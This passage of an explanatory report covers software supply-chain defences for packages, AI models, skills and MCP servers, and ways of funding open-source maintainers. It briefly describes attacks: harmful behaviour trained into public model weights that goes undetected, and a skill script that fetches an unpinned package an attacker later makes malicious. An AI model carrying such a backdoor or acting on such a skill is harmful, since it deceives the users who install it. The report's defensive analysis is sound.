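Robert checked the release dates in the npm registry and found that pnpm blocked scripts eighteen months before npm did. CodSpeed, which measures uv's speed, lists a proposal to give uv a default three-day delay as closed.

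pnpm's one-day default has a gap. If no version that fits the request is old enough, pnpm installs a newer one anyway, as Santos-Grueiro points out. A lookalike package created an hour ago has only new versions, so the default does not stop it. Setting the period explicitly makes it strict.

### Human review

On npm or PyPI, a release is available worldwide within seconds of its upload. The Linux distribution Debian adds human review and a waiting period. A Debian maintainer packages the new version and uploads it to a development branch called unstable. It moves to the testing branch after 2 to 10 days, depending on its urgency and the available tests, and reaches the stable version through a separate process. Nesbitt thinks the reviewers would tend to notice an obviously malicious script.

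Debian's reviewers did not notice the backdoor in XZ Utils. Andres Freund found it before it reached the stable release, so the slow release schedule protected users of that version more than code review did. Reviewers can also add flaws. In 2006 a Debian maintainer removed some lines from the encryption library OpenSSL, which made the keys it generated easy to guess, and nobody announced the problem until 2008. The slow schedule also leaves stable users with older software, and volunteers have to adapt security fixes to it.

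PyPI would need a very large staff to do the same. It received 3.9 million new files in 2025. At ten minutes a file, reviewing them would take 650,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for about 360 people. The real need would be lower, because a release often has several similar files. Reviewing only the first upload of each of the year's 130,000 new projects would take about 12 people. That might catch many lookalikes, but it would miss every hijack of an existing package, and an attacker could get past it by uploading something harmless first. Reviewers could do more good by concentrating on the releases with the greatest reach, just as vetting about 140 npm maintainers would have halved the average number of risky accounts in the 2018 data.

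### Pinning models and skills

Pinning a model to a commit fixes its exact contents and has fewer drawbacks than pinning a package, because weights rarely need security patches. If the model loads Python code from another repository, that code needs its own pin. Pinning doesn't help if the owner deletes the model, so a company should keep a copy of any model it depends on.

Many skill formats can't offer the same guarantee because their lock files, if they have any, usually leave out hashes. According to Nesbitt's review of skill registries, registries often already hash every file at publication, so the missing step is to write those hashes into the user's lock file.

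A hash of the skill's own files would not cover its dependencies. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company SafeDep in which a skill included a Python script that named a package without a version. At the time of review, the package was harmless or did not exist yet, so a reviewer could not have found any malware. The attacker could publish a malicious version later, and the tool that ran the script would fetch it. The skill's author could have prevented this by pinning the package and adding a lock file.

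Package manager settings can help with MCP servers from npm or PyPI. The GHAPPIER version of an MCP server was the latest release on npm for less than 36 minutes, so even a one-day wait would have kept it out. Users can't pin or delay a remote server, because its operator decides what runs there.

### Recalling a skill

Nesbitt found that many skill registries are only lists of Git repositories. The people who run such a list can remove an entry, but they can't reach users who have already copied the skill, and they may not know who those users are. Skill loaders could handle recalls better than package managers do, because a loader already reads the description of every installed skill when a session starts and could check a list of recalled versions at the same time.

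Some registries also have only one penalty, which hides everything an author has published. If a thief uses a stolen token to publish one bad release, the victim's other skills are hidden too. User reports can also be abused if a registry limits how many open reports each user can have but stops counting a report once the skill is hidden. A few accounts working together could then hide any number of competitors' skills. Under PyPI's proposal, ordinary users could not trigger a quarantine without a trusted researcher.

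### Delay and hidden behaviour

Waiting periods are not yet common for skills, and a developer who wants one for a model has to choose an older commit by hand. Commit dates can be unreliable because Git records whatever date the author's computer supplies. Nesbitt describes a similar flaw in Dependabot's delay for reusable build steps, which counts from the commit date, so a step written 100 days ago but released yesterday passes a seven-day wait. A model hub would have to count from when it received the files.

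Delaying installation helps only if somebody finds the problem during the delay. Malicious code in a model's files is sometimes found in time, though Hugging Face's scanners missed one real piece of malware for at least three days. Nobody is known to have caught harmful behaviour trained into the weights of an attacker's public model within a year. A longer delay would help only if someone tested the model during that time, and the tester would probably need to know what triggers the behaviour.

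A delay before installation may still help if someone uploads altered weights through a stolen account. The account's owner can't tell from the weights what the new model will do, but can recognize an upload they didn't make. A seven-day wait gives the owner time to notice it, provided they still check the account.

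## Paying and assisting maintainers

Monitoring an account takes time, and 60% of maintainers surveyed by Tidelift (2024), a company that pays maintainers with money from business customers, were unpaid. Several programmes now offer maintainers money, training or help from paid staff. They report in detail what they spent and did, but there is much less evidence that users became safer.

### Direct pay

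Tidelift sells companies a subscription and pays the maintainers of packages those companies use. In return, maintainers commit to a list of security practices. Tidelift calculates the payments each month from a snapshot of subscribers' usage, according to its *How we pay lifters*. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools and now owns Tidelift, says in *Tidelift* that payments also depend on a package's strategic importance. Few figures on the payments are public. Early on, Tidelift announced that it had reached $1 million for paying maintainers and guaranteed at least $10,000 each for selected packages, App Developer Magazine reported.

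*Survey Finds Compensation Drives Better Open Source Software Security Behavior* describes Tidelift's survey of 400 maintainers. Among paid maintainers, 76% used two-factor login, compared with 68% of unpaid ones. For tools that check code for mistakes, the figures were 75% and 59%. Pay may not have caused these gaps, since well-run projects probably attract money more easily. PyPI got all its publishers to use two-factor login by requiring it, without paying anyone.

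Tidelift also paid 26 projects to raise their scores on the OpenSSF Scorecard, an automated check that rates a project's security practices from 0 to 10. Their scores rose steadily over 20 months, while those of a comparison group stayed flat or fell. DFRLab's *O$$ Security* (2024), a study from the Atlantic Council think tank, notes that Tidelift described the comparison group only vaguely. Still, the trial followed the same projects over time, so it is better evidence than the survey is that pay changes what maintainers do. The improvement may not last if the payments stop, because 55% of the paid maintainers were neutral about continuing the work without pay or unlikely to do so.

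DFRLab's own study compared funded and unfunded projects among the 1,000 most popular packages on each of PyPI and npm. On PyPI, projects funded through Tidelift, the donation platform Open Collective or sponsorship of their GitHub organisation scored at least about a point higher on the Scorecard. On npm, Tidelift's money made little difference to the overall score. Sponsorship of individual developers seemed to have no effect. The researchers call the evidence moderate and warn that good practices may attract funding rather than result from it. The Scorecard measures security practices, and nobody appears to have tested whether attackers hijack funded packages less often.

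### Grants

Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund pays for the upkeep of basic open-source software anywhere in the world. OSOR's *Funding open source* (2025), a case study for the European Commission, reports that the fund has spent over €24.6 million on more than 60 projects since 2022, or roughly €400,000 each. Recipients sign a contract and receive the money as they complete agreed stages of work.

The smallest grant from the Sovereign Tech Agency's fund is €50,000. A 30-line utility could hardly use that much, even if thousands of packages depended on it. Larger projects want far more than the fund can give. The agency had received over 500 proposals worth more than €114 million since March 2023, while the fund had invested about €23.5 million by late 2024. The German parliament sets the fund's budget each year, so the fund can't promise maintainers a steady income. An evaluation of its results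 was under way in 2025.

GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund gives much smaller sums to more projects. Each gets $10,000, of which $6,000 comes during a three-week course and the rest at security check-ins six and twelve months later. *Strengthening Security with the GitHub Secure Open Source Fund* (2026), from the project evcc, describes roughly 20 video sessions with homework in between. According to GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026), the first three rounds paid $1.38 million to 138 projects. A fourth added more than $500,000 for 50 projects.

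GitHub reports that participants in the first three rounds resolved over 600 leaked secrets and issued 191 CVEs, which are public identifiers for security flaws. These figures count activity, and a rise in CVEs may mean that maintainers looked harder. The number of resolved secrets is probably the most useful figure, because removing a live token closes a known route to account takeover, but GitHub doesn't say how many of the secrets were publishing tokens or still worked. A fairer test would compare the projects with applicants that narrowly missed selection.

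### Security staff for a registry

Alpha-Omega, set up in 2022 with money from Microsoft, Google and later Amazon, pays for security work at large projects and registries. Its parent organisation, the Linux Foundation (2026), reports over 70 grants totalling more than $20 million. These include support for two security posts at the Python Software Foundation, held by Mike Fiedler and Seth Larson. After the LiteLLM and telnyx attacks, Fiedler and Larson worked with the maintainers to replace tokens and remove the malicious releases. Both projects then adopted trusted publishing.

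A registry's staff can protect projects that never apply for help. PyPI, for instance, now flags possible typosquatting when someone creates a project, which helps protect obscure packages as well as famous ones. If two security engineers together cost $400,000 a year, that is about 42 cents for each project on PyPI, while GitHub's fund could support 40 projects with the same money. This comparison overstates the registry's advantage because its staff can't review each project's code, but they can deal with stolen accounts and deceptive names in ways that no single maintainer can.

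The clearest before-and-after figure is for requests to take over a project's name. PyPI handled more than 500 of these in 2025 and went from a nine-month backlog to a first response in under a week on average. PyPI credits its support team and administrators for this, not the two security posts, so it supports the case for registry staff in general. The figure measures response time, not the number of successful attacks.

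The workload is growing too. PyPI gained about 360 projects a day in 2025 and nearly 900 a day in 2026, according to OpenSSF (2026). In the Eclipse Foundation's *Open infrastructure is not free*, organisations that run registries argue that payments should rise with usage. Packagist, the PHP package registry, now asks large commercial users to become sponsors but remains free for individuals and smaller companies.

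### Adopting orphaned packages

Users of an abandoned package could maintain it together, but they often don't. *We Feel Like We're Winging It* (Miller, Kästner and Vasilescu, 2023) explains that everyone benefits if somebody writes a migration guide or takes over, but each user hopes somebody else will do it. The paper cites an earlier study of popular GitHub projects in which nobody took over 59% of the abandoned ones.

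Jazzband, founded in 2015, got around this problem for a group of Python projects by letting every member change any of them. It cost little, but in March 2026 its founder, Jannis Leidel, announced that it would close. He wrote that a flood of AI-generated contributions had made it unsafe to give access to everyone who joined. Shared access also increases the number of accounts worth stealing. If each of 1,000 members had an independent 0.1% chance of losing their account in a given year, the chance of at least one loss would be 63%. A collective could reduce this risk by letting many people propose changes but only a few publish them.

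AI may also let a company maintain its own copy of an abandoned package, an idea raised in Sustain's *Courtney Miller on Maintainer Burnout and Software Abandonment* (2026). The company would no longer depend on a stranger's account. But if a thousand companies did this, each would have to find and fix the same flaws separately.

### What AI does to the workload

Maintainers were short of time before AI-generated reports arrived. In *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug Bounty Reports* (2024), seven interviewed maintainers said they struggled to find time to review reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, wrote in July 2025 that about 20% of that year's security reports were AI-generated rubbish and that only about 5% of all reports described a real flaw. He stopped paying rewards for reports at the end of January 2026. Skilled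 people using AI tools had also helped him, and in autumn 2025 he said one researcher's AI-assisted list had led to around 50 fixes.

Better reports can mean more work. Suppose a maintainer receives 100 reports, takes half an hour to check each one and needs four hours to fix each real flaw. The total is 70 hours if 5% of the reports are real, most of it spent on false reports, and 290 hours if 60% are real. The software gets safer, but a volunteer has to find about four times as many hours or leave known flaws open. Woeste (2026), of the security-audit organisation OSTIF, describes a growing backlog of reported vulnerabilities.

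In March 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies gave $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, largely to help maintainers cope with such reports. When the Linux Foundation announced the money, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux maintainer, said grants alone would not solve the problem. He expected OpenSSF's help with sorting and processing reports to do more.

The PHP emergency of October 2026 shows how little time a project may have to respond to a serious flaw. Researchers using OpenAI and Google models had found two critical flaws in the language, which runs an estimated 70% of websites, and the project released fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes how news of the flaws leaked early and led the BBC and others to restrict access to their sites. Within five days attackers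 had broken into decoy servers, though SC Media UK had found no reports of mass attacks. Since 2021, PHP has had a foundation that pays core developers, but a package with one unpaid maintainer could receive an equally urgent report while that person was on holiday.

AI can also do some of the repair. In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs that prevented a proof. A computer can check such a proof, so the maintainer doesn't have to trust the model that wrote it. Earlier work of this kind took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) gives the example of the seL4 operating system kernel, which took 20 person-years.

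A proof covers only the property that was proved. One of the new proofs rules out memory errors in certain test programs for inputs up to a set size. It would not rule out code that reads a password and sends it to a stranger, because code can do this without memory errors. Someone also has to recheck the proof for each new version and accept any patch. These proofs therefore reduce accidental flaws in neglected code but do little to stop an attacker who has stolen a maintainer's account.

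### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024, puts most of its duties on manufacturers, meaning those who sell software or connected devices in the EU. From 11 December 2027, they must design products securely, check the components they use, including free ones, and fix flaws for at least five years in most cases. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component must tell its maintainer and share any fix it has written. The Act does not require manufacturers to pay maintainers, but the duty to share fixes could provide maintainers with help repairing flaws.

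The Act's reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. These duties also cover products that were on sale before the Act.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act uses the term "open-source software stewards" for foundations and companies that give lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use but don't sell it themselves. From December 2027, stewards must have a security policy, cooperate with authorities, and report some exploited flaws and incidents. They are exempt from the Act's fines, which for manufacturers can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

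Unpaid individuals who publish free software without trying to make money from it have no duties under the Act. A lone volunteer also can't be a steward, because stewards must be organisations. Accepting a company's financial support does not by itself make a project commercial, but a maintainer who sells the software or charges for support at a profit may count as a manufacturer. The same distinction should protect hobbyists who upload a model or skill. Hosting other people's software on an open repository doesn't by itself make a registry responsible for it.

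The Act may still affect volunteers, because companies checking the components they use may send the volunteers questionnaires. OpenSSF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) counts over 5,700 enrolments in its course on the Act, which suggests that many developers are unsure how it applies to them.

### Who would pay for models, servers and skills

Existing funds support some AI software. The fourth round of GitHub's fund included the MCP servers n8n-MCP and Serena, as well as OpenClaw, according to GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security in the AI era* (2026). Alpha-Omega paid for a security audit of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. All four are conventional software projects. None of the 117 projects in GitHub's last two rounds appears to mainly publish model weights, and the Sovereign Tech Fund's rules describe libraries, protocols and development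 tools. A volunteer who converts popular models into other formats would fit neither fund well.

The companies that host models and skills are the most obvious source of money. Hugging Face, unlike PyPI, is a business. AI developers are another possible source, because they have a stake in the accounts that distribute copies of their models.

GitHub says it invited OpenClaw because it was the site's fastest-growing open-source project. Choosing projects by growth can miss a small package that thousands of others need. A funder could instead use Tsakpinis and colleagues' impact measure, which multiplies the change in a package's maintenance score by the number of packages affected. Suppose one package affects 1,000 packages and scores 9 out of 10, while another affects 200 and scores 0. Raising the first to 10 gains 1,000 points, and raising the second to 10 gains 2,000. If the aim is to prevent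 decline, the first matters more because it could lose 9,000 points, while the second already scores 0.

Tsakpinis and colleagues used this method to compare a list chosen by impact with the PyPI packages that three existing schemes support.

| How the packages were chosen | Packages | Share of possible improvement | Share of possible decline | With a donation link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modelled impact | 730 | 80.0% | 82.2% | 33.6% |
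| Tidelift, full support | 277 | 22.7% | 38.7% | 76.9% |
| Ecosyste.ms fund for widely reused projects | 97 | 25.9% | 38.0% | 58.8% |
| GitHub Sponsors, at least one donation to the owner | 20,433 | 27.9% | 36.7% | 99.99% |

The first list scores highest partly because the researchers chose it by the same measure they used to judge it. Comparing the other three is more informative. The Ecosyste.ms fund achieves about as much as GitHub Sponsors with a tiny fraction as many packages. Nearly all the maintainers on the impact list give contact details, but two thirds of the packages have no donation link, so a funder would have to write to their maintainers first.

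The figures assume that support raises every package to a perfect score, which nobody has observed. The score also counts only activity in the last 90 days, so a finished utility looks neglected. Paying for more changes to it would be pointless, but a security key and a second trusted person with publishing rights could help a lot. In 2022 Google offered 4,000 free security keys to maintainers of the most downloaded 1% of projects on PyPI, an inexpensive way to direct support by usage.

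A model hub could do the same, counting separate users instead of raw downloads. Giving $10,000 to each of the 100 personal accounts with the most users would cost $1 million, or 8% of what the AI companies and their partners gave in March. For MCP servers and skills, the ranking should also account for permissions. A skill that can read its 500 users' email may deserve help before one that has 5,000 users but only formats text.
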